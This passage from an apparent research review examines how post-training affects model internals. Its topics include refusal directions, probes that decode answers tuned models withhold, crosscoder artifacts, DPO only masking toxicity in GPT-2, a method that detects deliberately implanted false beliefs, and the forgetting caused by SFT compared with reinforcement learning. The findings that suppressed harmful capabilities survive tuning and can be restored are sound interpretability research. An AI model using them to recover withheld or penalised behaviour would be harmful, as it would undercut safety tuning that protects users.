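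In one exception, adding the base model's direction to the SFT version made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues suggest that SFT leaves a model prone to refusing and that the assistant's later DPO training reduced this tendency. But the assistant was not trained from that SFT version, so comparing the two cannot test this explanation. They also report that transfer failed in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-1.5-0.5B. That is accurate for Gemma, but in Qwen, removing the base model's direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, not far from the 4% achieved by removing the post-trained model's own direction.

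Refusal directions transfer better from tuned models to base models than the other way around. Du and colleagues cite earlier work by Kissane and colleagues (2024), who successfully steered base models with refusal directions from tuned ones. This is the opposite of the pattern for facts, probably because the two tests require different things. A base model was trained on text that includes many refusals, and it can write one when steered to. But the difference in how it represents harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect their topics, and the tuned model's refusals depend on a different signal.

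A refusal direction seems fairly durable once SFT has built it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) took refusal vectors from SFT checkpoints in four model families and used them to steer the same models after several kinds of further training. The SFT vectors kept working after every method except one that amplified refusal by steering the model during training.

### Answers that a tuned model withholds

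A model that declines a question may still represent the answer. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, looked for such answers in two Gemma 2 models and Yi-6B. They used questions that assistants tend to refuse, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. Many of these numbers have no sound factual basis, so the study measures associations the models learned, true or not.

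The researchers gave each model a neutral sentence, "This document describes", followed by a name, and saved the activations at the last token. They fitted a linear probe to predict the base model's numerical answer from its activations. Then they applied it to the tuned model's activations and compared the predictions with the numbers that model normally withheld.

For many attributes of countries and occupations, the base model's probe predicted these numbers about as well as a probe fitted to the tuned model. Results were best for countries, where probes fitted to the three tuned models all reached correlations above 0.8 for average IQ. The base model's probe often transferred poorly for political figures and synthetic names. In many of these cases the tuned model's own probe also did badly, so these failures are little evidence that fine-tuning erased a stable association. There may never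 have been one.

Shrivastava and Holtzman also asked whether the tuned models use the associations. They had the models compare up to 15,000 pairs for each type of entity, judging, for example, which of two occupations has a higher share of women. They then ranked the entities from these judgments, using the formula that reward models use for preferences. In the larger Gemma model, the rankings of occupations by share of women and by average IQ each correlated with the probe's predictions at above 0.7.

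The researchers conclude that models actively use the withheld information, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the information is present. Tuned models normally decline to make these comparisons too, so the comparisons are a second kind of withheld answer rather than ordinary behaviour. The researchers did not intervene on the activations, and they report the best layer for each attribute, which makes the correlations look stronger. A probe might also detect something related to the attribute, such as a country's wealth. "Suppressed" is a fair description of the associations that transferred, at least for numerical attributes in models of up to nine billion parameters. It is still unknown whether those associations influence the advice these assistants give every day.

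### A judgment the tuning data left out

Laubrock also asked six base models and their tuned versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI, a judgment that nobody had tried to suppress. Probes separated the two kinds of text well in every model. The models' own answers were poor before tuning and on average worse after it, with d′ falling by 0.34 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56).

Post-training hardly changed how the models represented the texts. Probes fitted on base models lost at most 0.15 d′ on average when applied to the tuned models' activations for the text itself. The loss was larger at the last token, where the answer forms, averaging between 0.7 and 1.9 d′ in the upper third of the network.

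Patching activations between checkpoints also traced the change mainly to how the model processes the question after the text. On summaries of textbook chapters, Apertus scored 0.43 before SFT and −0.04 after it. When Laubrock replaced the SFT model's activations for the summary with the base model's halfway through the network, the score stayed near zero, at −0.11. Replacing the activations for the question that followed the summary raised it to 0.41. (In the lower half of the network, the activations for the summary did carry part of the difference.) So the concept survived, and SFT mainly changed how the model used it to answer.

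The amount of practice in the SFT data may explain why SFT improved OLMo 2's answers about negated statements but worsened its answers about authorship on two of the three collections of texts. Laubrock searched the data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. The search could have missed requests with unusual wording, and two judgments are too few to establish a pattern.

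An experiment gives firmer evidence that the training data matter. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to OLMo 2's fine-tuning raised d′ on unseen news to 4.28, compared with 0.13 when the labels were random. The same correctly labelled examples lowered d′ on short chat messages to −0.58, because the features that mark AI writing in news do not mark it the same way in chats. Authorship is a factual judgment, not a value, but the result suggests that a little training on one kind of text can determine how well a model applies a concept to other kinds.

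### Features that only look new

All these experiments test concepts that the researchers chose in advance. A crosscoder looks for whatever differs between two models. It learns a dictionary of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept, from the activations of both models as they read the same text. For each text it produces one list of feature strengths f_j, most of them zero, and uses it to reconstruct both sets of activations:

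base activation ≈ Σ f_j b_j + constant

chat activation ≈ Σ f_j c_j + constant

Here b_j and c_j are the vectors for feature j in the base model and the chat model. If b_j has zero length and c_j does not, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

Early crosscoders kept the list short with a penalty proportional to f_j(‖b_j‖ + ‖c_j‖). *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed two ways this penalty can make shared concepts look new.

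They call the first "complete shrinkage". In a simplified example, a feature's strength is 1 and the crosscoder sets its vector length d in each model to minimise (a − d)² + 0.6d, where a is how strongly the concept is present in that model. The best length is a − 0.3, or zero if a is below 0.3. A concept with a = 1 in the chat model and a = 0.25 in the base model gets lengths of 0.7 and 0. The dictionary then lists it as exclusive to the chat model, although the base model had it at a quarter of the strength.

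In latent decoupling, the dictionary represents a concept shared by both models with a separate entry for each model. The penalty is f‖b‖ + f‖c‖ whether the dictionary uses one shared entry or two entries that each have a zero vector for the other model, so it doesn't favor the shared entry. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one per model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

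To check for these errors, they measured how well each "chat-only" feature explained the base model's activations compared with the chat model's. In Gemma 2 2B, a standard crosscoder had labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most failed the check. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the strongest features and does not penalise vector length, largely avoided the problem. Its chat-only features represented several triggers for refusal, a user stating something false, and questions about the model's own feelings, among other things.

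These features also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features that BatchTopK ranked as most specific to the chat model and added the top half of them to the base model's activations. When they ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, the added features closed 50% of the gap in KL divergence near the start of a response, compared with 6% for the bottom half. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. That agrees with Laubrock's finding that much of what tuning changes appears after the text. Even the improved crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs, so its chat-only features are only candidates for concepts that tuning created.

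Narrow fine-tuning, which teaches a model one specific thing, produces the opposite error. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain that such training makes small, rare changes, which contribute little to a crosscoder's reconstruction error. A crosscoder with a limited number of active features uses them for concepts that occur often in both models, and misses the change. The researchers compared earlier methods with their own on ten models with known alterations, such as a false belief that professional bakers recommend a 450°F oven for cakes. The best earlier method found a feature that controlled the altered behaviour in only six models. Their own method, which reserves part of the crosscoder's dictionary for differences between the models, found one in all ten. Given two identical models, it found no meaningful difference.

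Crosscoders can therefore overstate or understate how much tuning added, depending on their design and on how broad the tuning was. Some features that Kassem and colleagues recovered also worked in the model before fine-tuning. Steering that model along the baking feature made it endorse the false claim about ovens, which it otherwise rejected. They interpret similar results for harmful behaviour as signs of a capability that was already present but inactive. Steering alone does not establish that the model already had the disposition, though their interpretation may be right.

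## A concept the tuning penalised: toxicity in GPT-2

Apart from refusal, most of the concepts in the last two sections were not targets of post-training. Toxicity in GPT-2 was a target, and the tuning penalised it, since every training pair trained the model to favour a harmless text over a toxic one. The results give only modest support to the inference that if a model keeps a concept its training penalised, it will also keep concepts its training didn't target.

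In the original study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter base model that OpenAI released in 2019.

### How GPT-2 produces toxic text

Each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers contains a block of 4,096 neurons, called an MLP. Every neuron has two vectors. Its key, k, determines when the neuron becomes active, and its value, v, is what the neuron then adds to the model's activations. If x is the activation vector entering the block, the output is

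MLP(x) = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = g(x · kᵢ)

The function g is large when x points along the key and close to zero when x points away from it. Tuning could therefore stop a neuron from promoting insults either by changing the neuron's own vectors or by keeping x from pointing along the key, which would leave the neuron intact but inactive.

To find the relevant neurons, Lee and colleagues fitted a linear probe to 561,808 online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction and checked which words each one makes more likely. Many promoted swear words, and one promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

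These vectors affect what the model writes. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, GPT-2's continuations had an average toxicity of 0.453, according to an automated scorer that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Subtracting one of the vectors from the final layer's activations lowered this to 0.305.

### Why Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypassed the vectors

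The tuning data consisted of 24,576 pairs of continuations of sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation in each pair without steering, and the rejected one while being steered towards toxic text with the toxicity probe. The same probe was used to identify the toxic neurons, so the tuning penalised the concept about as directly as preference pairs allow.

After roughly 6,000 pairs, average toxicity had fallen to 0.208, and the model's fluency had hardly changed. The original model continued "You are such a piece of" with a swear word, while the tuned model continued it with "work".

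The weights had barely changed. Every parameter vector, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But the toxic neurons were now less active on the same prompts. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a consistent shift in x, away from the region where those neurons become active. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset.

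Most of the value vectors in earlier layers had moved in the opposite direction to the offset. But GPT-2's neurons have slightly negative activations when they are inactive, and multiplying a change by a negative number reverses it. Thousands of nearly inactive neurons therefore each pushed x a little in the direction of the offset. *MetaSteer* (2026) similarly approximates DPO as adding a single vector to the model's hidden state.

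Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the capability without removing it. The weights barely changed, but that alone is weak evidence, because the same tiny changes halved the model's toxicity and could in principle have disabled the capability too. The stronger evidence is that the toxic neurons kept their old vectors while becoming less active, and that the researchers could restore the old behaviour. In this report's terms, DPO suppressed toxicity. However, the result is mainly about producing toxic words, and is less informative about how well the tuned model recognises toxicity in other people's writing.

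### Most of the effect came from other neurons

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-authored, found that quietening a few toxic neurons only partly explains DPO's effect. Readers of the earlier study could naturally have inferred that this was the main mechanism.

They trained GPT-2 medium and three larger models on the same pairs, then used activation patching to isolate the toxic neurons' contribution. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic-aligned neurons to their average values after DPO and left everything else unchanged. If reducing these neurons' activations fully explained the drop in toxicity, the patched model should have been about as non-toxic as the tuned one.

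| Model | Toxicity before DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | After DPO | Share of the fall explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |

Yang and colleagues used a different toxicity scorer, so their figures for GPT-2 don't match the earlier ones. The paper puts toxic neurons at fewer than 0.05% of all MLP neurons, but the 256 neurons in these tests make up 0.06% to 0.26%, depending on the model. The 0.05% figure roughly fits a stricter definition, which counts only neurons whose most strongly promoted words include a toxic one. That definition left 3 to 59 neurons per model, which explained 0.4% to 19.7% of the fall.

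The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. If w is the probe's direction, neuron i contributes mᵢ(vᵢ · w) to toxicity. This contribution can fall when an active neuron whose value points towards toxicity becomes less active, or when a neuron whose value points away from toxicity becomes more active. The second change helps even if the neuron is nearly inactive. For example, if vᵢ · w is −1 and the activation is −0.10, the neuron adds 0.10 to toxicity, and raising its activation to −0.08 cuts this to 0.08.

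Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, by whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before tuning. In GPT-2, patching the roughly 4,000 positively activated neurons that point towards toxicity accounted for 41% of DPO's reduction. Also patching the negatively activated neurons that point away from it brought the toxicity score to 0.216, almost the same as DPO's. Patching all four groups reproduced between 85% and 121% of DPO's effect across the four models.

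That last result is partly built into the method, because the groups contain every neuron that moved in the helpful direction (52% to 58% of the total) and leave out all those that moved the other way and made toxicity worse. A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses no information from the tuned model. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, choosing the neurons and the direction of change based on each neuron's alignment with the probe and its original activation. This lowered toxicity to 0.203 in GPT-2 and 0.241 in Llama, about as far as DPO had, with some loss on a measure of text quality. Tiny changes spread across many neurons are therefore enough to reduce toxicity by about as much as DPO does.

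The four groups may not be natural ones, because they depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues split it into three directions in GPT-2, about three-quarters of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity along at least one of them and away from it along another. The correction changes the account of how DPO suppresses toxicity, but it doesn't overturn the conclusion that the capability remains, and Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as "thinly masked".

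### Penalising the representation itself

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of DPO using the same data. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, they found that DPO made small changes spread over many words and layers of GPT-2, and that toxicity partly returned after light retraining. The neurons that changed most were those most closely aligned with the toxic direction or most opposed to it, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that both kinds of neuron matter.

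They compared DPO with their own method, REPO, which penalises the model's activations. REPO trains a small classifier to detect toxic continuations from the activations at each token, and trains the model to make toxic and harmless continuations indistinguishable to the classifier while keeping its old predictions on harmless text. In GPT-2 medium, REPO reduced toxicity on the standard prompts from 0.513 to 0.206, only slightly lower than the 0.224 reached with DPO. But REPO changed the network more deeply, especially where it processed toxic words, and its effect lasted better under retraining. Some toxicity still came back, so even REPO did not clearly erase the capability.

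Penalising a model's outputs can thus look almost the same in an ordinary test as penalising its representations. Ordinary preference tuning penalises only the outputs. Toxicity is also hard to remove by working on one part of the network. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports poor results from an approach based on a method for removing hazardous knowledge, and attributes them to toxicity being spread across layers.

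### Thin wrappers over old skills

Nobody knows exactly which skills a language model trained on web text has before tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* by building small models whose skills they could specify. They compiled a program directly into the weights of some models and trained others on artificial strings of letters.

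In the main task, a model that could count the a's in a string had to learn to count the b's. Jain and colleagues sometimes built the fine-tuning data so that each string had one more b than a. A model could then get every answer right by counting the a's, as before, and adding one. They call such a small addition to an existing skill a wrapper.

They tested for wrappers by pruning, which means deleting parts of the network. They searched for the neurons whose removal would most improve the tuned model's performance on its old task. Deleting just 5 to 15 of them restored its ability to count a's and made it worse at the new task. Deleting so few neurons could hardly have created a counting skill, so the old one must still have been there. Linear probes could also still recover the number of a's from the tuned model's activations, which supports the same conclusion.

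Wrappers appeared when counting b's had been very rare in pretraining (0.1% of the counting examples), the fine-tuning data offered the shortcut, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was about a hundredth of its pretraining value. With a rate ten times higher, probes recovered the old count less accurately. If pretraining had included many examples of counting b's, the model instead strengthened that skill and mostly kept the old one.

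Jain and colleagues also ran an experiment on a feature closer to a value. They trained small language models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. Probes still detected the plot-twist feature in the tuned models. The researchers also retrained these models to write twists and compared them with a control model whose pretraining had contained none, which is the comparison the definition of "erased" requires.

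Several of the tuned models had never really stopped writing twists, so the fairest comparison is between the control and the two tuned models that also started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of retraining, those two wrote twists in 56% and 44% of their stories, and the control did in 31%. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 16 stories, so the gap between 44% and 31% could be just two stories. The prediction error is better evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the tuned models reached a level that the control never did.

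Lee and colleagues noticed that DPO had spread its changes through the whole of GPT-2, unlike the wrappers Jain and colleagues found, where the changes were concentrated in a few late components. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference, because ordinary fine-tuning has no such term. Yang and colleagues agree, but this remains a conjecture, and the studies also differ in their models, tasks and learning rates.

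Some evidence from much larger models suggests that tuning can involve only a small change. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured how much added information a model needs to perform well at mathematics, translation or following instructions. In models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, as little as 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some tasks. Pretrained models, though, often needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best performance, while post-trained models needed far less. This fits the idea that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. But the study measures how small an adaptation can be, which may differ from how much a developer's training actually changed the model, and it doesn't test values.

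### From penalised concepts to ignored ones

These results may extend to untargeted values. DPO trained GPT-2 directly to be less toxic, and the toxic neurons survived anyway. Training puts no such direct pressure on a value it doesn't target. If the KL penalty preserved the toxic neurons, it should also preserve whatever produces an untargeted value, at least on the kinds of prompts used in training.

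This argument is weakened by the fact that a penalty gives the model a use for the concept. Part of DPO's effect came from strengthening neurons that point directly away from toxicity, so the concept may have survived partly because it was penalised. Training on code or mathematics gives the model no such use for a concept like the suffering of fish. If that training changes the parameters that encode the concept, nothing in the reward favours keeping it. GPT-2's tuning was a poor test of this kind of forgetting, which is caused by unrelated data rather than a penalty on outputs, because it consisted of a few thousand pairs of short Wikipedia continuations.

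In the story models, leaving a behaviour out of the fine-tuning data apparently suppressed it less than training against it did. The mildest of the three fine-tuning methods only filtered the twist stories out of the data. Afterwards, 44% or 69% of the models' stories still contained a twist, depending on the learning rate, compared with 12% under one of the stronger methods. This evidence is only suggestive because there were so few stories.

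Two newer studies show that old computations can persist in larger models and outside toxicity. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied questions where a supplied passage contradicts what Llama-3-8B learned in pretraining. DPO raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 59% to 89%. The researchers switched off each of the 32 attention layers in turn to test whether it helped or hindered the preferred answer. Tuning had reversed the average effect of 8 layers, but 11 still hindered the preferred answer.

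*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) tracked directions for valence, roughly how good or bad a state is, through the training of OLMo-2-32B. This is closer to the case of an ignored concept, since presumably nobody designed the preference data with valence in mind. The directions hardly changed after pretraining, but their influence on the model's choices grew markedly during DPO. So preference tuning can make a model use a representation more while leaving it in place, whereas in GPT-2 it left the toxic neurons in place but reduced their use.

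These results make it unlikely that a short round of preference tuning erases a well-established concept, and the evidence no longer comes from GPT-2 alone. They are much weaker evidence about the long reinforcement learning runs in current recipes, which none of these experiments include. They also don't show whether an ignored value will keep guiding the model's behaviour. If a model's concern for fish survived only in the way toxicity did, it might have little effect on what the model does.

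## What fine-tuning forgets, and what only seems forgotten

Training on unrelated data can damage an untargeted value by accident. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old knowledge or skills when a neural network trains on something new, and researchers have studied it since the 1980s. It happens because old and new knowledge share the same parameters, but training measures error only on the new examples, so an old answer can become wrong without affecting that error.

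Most of this research measures facts and skills, which are easier to score than values, but it shows how a model can seem to have lost something it still has.

### Answers that a little practice restores

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) proposed that in many sudden losses of performance, the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the old task. They call this spurious forgetting.

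To test this, they needed a model whose knowledge they could specify exactly. They invented 200,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birthday and a university, and trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of them. The model then learned to answer questions about the same people, which taught it a format but no new facts. Finally, it learned to answer questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered.

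Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues then took checkpoints from throughout training, retrained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Retraining could therefore restore the model's way of answering without teaching it the answers being tested. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the final one, so the new training had suppressed nearly all the old facts but erased few of them.

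The early steps changed the weights in much the same space as the original question training had, which suggests that they mostly undid it. The layers nearest the input seemed especially important. When Zheng and colleagues froze the seven lowest layers and stopped once the model had learned the new task, final accuracy on the old questions was 44% instead of 11%. Mixing in 20% of the old data worked better, at 77%. Freezing is still useful when the old data is unavailable or nobody knows which old abilities need protecting.

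### A collapse that reverses itself

Zheng and colleagues had to retrain on old questions to recover most of the answers. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where old facts partly returned without the model seeing them again.

They also used invented biographies, but randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A had answers only from the first half, and the 2,000 in group B only from the second. A small transformer learned all these facts perfectly and then trained on 500 new people.

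If the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly. If they came only from B's half, recall of B was mostly intact, but recall of A went through three phases:

- **Collapse:** recall dropped quickly, well before the model had learned the new facts.
- **Recovery:** recall partly returned as the model learned them.
- **Erosion:** recall then declined slowly and did not return.

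Palit and colleagues explain these phases with a memory simple enough to analyse. It stores each fact as a key, which stands for the question, paired with an answer. The key for fact i is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

where μ is a unit vector that all facts share, eᵢ is a random unit vector belonging to that fact alone, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. In a biography, the shared part corresponds roughly to the wording "The hometown of ... is", and the individual part to the person's name. The memory multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get a hidden state, h = W₁k. It then rescales this state to a fixed length, a step called normalization that transformers also use, and a second matrix reads off the answer.

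Training on new facts changes W₁. The memory uses the same matrix for old facts, so their hidden states move too. For an old fact a, the movement is

rate of change of hₐ = −(1/n) Σ (k_b · kₐ) δ_b

where the sum runs over the n new facts and δ_b is the error of new fact b, measured at its hidden state. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are almost at right angles, so the individual parts contribute almost nothing to k_b · kₐ. What remains is the shared part, which is about α for every pair of facts. The equation becomes

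rate of change of hₐ ≈ −α × (average error of the new facts)

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old states move in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α.

The average error is large only if the individual errors point in a similar direction. They do when all the new answers are in the second half of the vocabulary, because the memory initially spreads probability over both halves and every new fact shifts it towards the second, including for A's facts. The correct answer for someone in A may still rank above every other first-half answer, but it now ranks below answers from the second half. When the simulated memory's recall of A was at its lowest, 17%, the correct answer still ranked first within its own half for 93% of A's facts.

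This common push is also much faster than learning individual facts. In the simulations, which used 128 new facts and α = 0.5, each new fact's own error affected its hidden state with a weight of 1/128, while the average error affected every state with a weight of 1/2.

### How normalization brings the facts back

Let s be the distance the states have moved in the shared direction, and σ the size of the part that distinguishes one new fact from another. If all new facts have the same s and σ, then

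rate of change of s = α√d × σ(σG − sI) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here d is the number of dimensions. G measures how strongly the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the memory's current predictions, and I measures the same thing for the individual parts. Only the bracket σG − sI can change sign, so its sign determines whether the shift grows or shrinks.

At first G is positive, because moving in the shared direction puts the guesses in the correct half of the vocabulary. After that, the shared direction doesn't help distinguish among the answers in that half, and G falls to nearly zero. But I is still negative, because the individual parts of the new facts produce confident wrong answers. −sI is therefore positive, so the shift keeps growing. The state's total length is fixed, so a larger shared part leaves less room for the misleading individual part.

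After the memory has learned the new people one by one, I becomes positive. A large shared part now obscures useful information, so training shrinks it. This also moves the old states back, because they depend on the same matrix, and many of A's facts become readable again. Without normalization, the equation reduces to α × G, which has no term to reverse the shift, and A never recovered in the simulations.

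Erosion comes from the small overlaps left out of the approximation. Each old key overlaps slightly with the individual parts of the new keys, so every old state also drifts in its own way. Nothing in the equations reverses this drift. When the memory eventually got a fact from A wrong, it returned the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact.

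Preventing a sudden loss of access does little to prevent lasting loss. Palit and colleagues removed the shared part of every update during training. This prevented the collapse completely, but after 5,000 steps recall of A was 45%, no better than the 51% in ordinary training. Rehearsing a few old facts raised the lowest recall of the unrehearsed facts from 17% to 50%, but their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

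### Tests in transformers

The same pattern appeared in the small transformer. At the lowest point of its collapse, the model recalled only 12% of A's facts, but ranked the correct answer first within its own half for 86% of A's facts. Palit and colleagues then calculated the average change in the model's output scores across A's facts about each attribute, and subtracted it. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the subtraction contains no information about any particular person.

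The timing of the recovery also fits this explanation. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. Recovery therefore depended on how much the model had learned, not how long it had trained. A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper.

These transformers were trained on data designed to produce the effect. For a more realistic test, Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts and tracked 422 real-world facts. In one run, the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned details such as employers and birthplaces. In another, they were about real products whose manufacturers the model didn't know.

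To undo the shift, they took each of 112 weight matrices and removed the single pattern that accounted for the largest share of its total change. That pattern made up about 15% of a typical matrix's change, measured by squared size. The model had recalled 87% of the old facts before fine-tuning.

| New facts | Step | New facts recalled | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
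| Invented people | 80 | 3% | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 90% | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 46% | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 100% | 55% | 79% |

Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, from 100% to 66% in the last row. But the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts, compared with 72% for the unedited model when it had learned 66% of the new ones, so the edit may have done more than undo part of the training.

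Old facts began to return on their own only in the run with invented people. Palit and colleagues suggest this is because an invented name gives no clue about the person's employer, while a product often gives a clue about its maker, as a car model does. The shared direction would then keep helping with products, and training would never remove it. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of facts differ in other ways and the researchers tested only one pretrained model. They also expect recovery to be weaker on real data than in their deliberately extreme memory model.

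Assistant tuning probably resembles the products more than the invented people. Its example responses share a tone and format, which keep helping the model predict the next response however long training lasts. If tuning creates a shift like the one in OLMo 2, continued tuning may never reverse it, and a pretrained value could stay suppressed without being erased. No one has tested this. The mechanism also can't by itself explain the 40-degree turn in OLMo-3's moral directions, because adding the same vector to moral and neutral texts leaves the difference between their averages unchanged.

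### Reinforcement learning and imitation compared

In the experiments so far, models learned to predict text that the researchers supplied, as in SFT. Reinforcement learning often does less damage.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the three-billion-parameter assistant Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. In reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT models were trained on correct answers written by DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

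The researchers trained dozens of models with each method, using different settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and older abilities. The older abilities tested in the language models included general knowledge, coding and following instructions. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss of older abilities. SFT could match that improvement only by losing older abilities, and the loss was steepest in mathematics.

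Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen assistants with one to eight billion parameters. They trained each model on one task and measured the average change in accuracy on the others, along with a mathematics test and two safety tests. The SFT data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. These are the results for the two larger models, in percentage points:

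| Model and new task | SFT: gain on new task | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain on new task | RL: loss elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
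| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative loss means the other abilities improved slightly. Reinforcement learning gained more than SFT in three of the six rows and still lost almost nothing, so it didn't preserve those abilities merely by learning less.

### Why the model's own samples matter

Both groups attribute the difference mainly to on-policy data, which is text the model itself produces during training. In SFT, the text usually comes from another source and doesn't change as the model learns.

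A toy task from Shenfeld and colleagues shows why this could matter. A network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any even digit if the image is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Suppose, for illustration, that when shown a 4 it starts with a probability of 0.40 on "4", 0.10 on "0" and 0.50 on odd digits. Reinforcement learning rewards "4" and "0" equally, so in the ideal case it removes all probability from the odd digits and keeps the 4-to-1 odds between the even ones, ending at 0.80 and 0.20. The formula for ideal preference tuning gives this result as β approaches zero.

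One of the SFT versions labelled every even digit "0". A network that learns this perfectly ends with a probability of 1 on "0". The networks trained with reinforcement learning and SFT are both always correct, but the KL divergence from the starting point is log(1/0.5), or 0.69, after reinforcement learning and log(1/0.1), or 2.30, after SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the perfect solution closest to the starting point. Real networks don't satisfy all these assumptions, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

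Whether an answer expresses an untargeted value is a choice of the same kind as the one between "4" and "0".

Experiments on language models support the idea that on-policy data limits forgetting. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, a simple on-policy method that learns only from the model's correct answers forgot roughly as little as full reinforcement learning. A method that also learned from wrong answers, but used text from other sources, forgot roughly as much as SFT. Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning had little effect on forgetting, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

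The samples also have to be reasonably recent. When Chen and colleagues ran SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began, the model still forgot a great deal. It forgot little or nothing when it wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. This is useful in practice because generating text once per pass takes less compute than generating it at every step.

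### Where the two explanations differ

For Shenfeld and colleagues, on-policy data matter because they keep the model close to where it started. They measured the KL divergence between the starting and tuned models on the new task alone, and used it to predict losses on old tasks. In the digit experiment, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods. In language models it explained 71%. The size of the weight changes explained at most 58% in the digit experiment. (The divergence averages over the starting model's outputs, whereas the usual penalty averages over the tuned model's. The usual version was almost as good a predictor, at 93%.)

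They also constructed ideal SFT labels for the digits, which were always correct and as close as possible to the starting network's outputs. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. If closeness is what matters, SFT should cause little forgetting as long as the examples resemble what the model would have written anyway.

Chen and colleagues instead emphasise how the two methods move probability. They picture a model's outputs as two separate clusters, one for old abilities and one for the new task. SFT heavily penalises a model for giving any example low probability, so the new cluster has to spread to cover every example, which takes probability from the old one. Reinforcement learning can move the new cluster towards the rewarded responses while leaving the old one unchanged.

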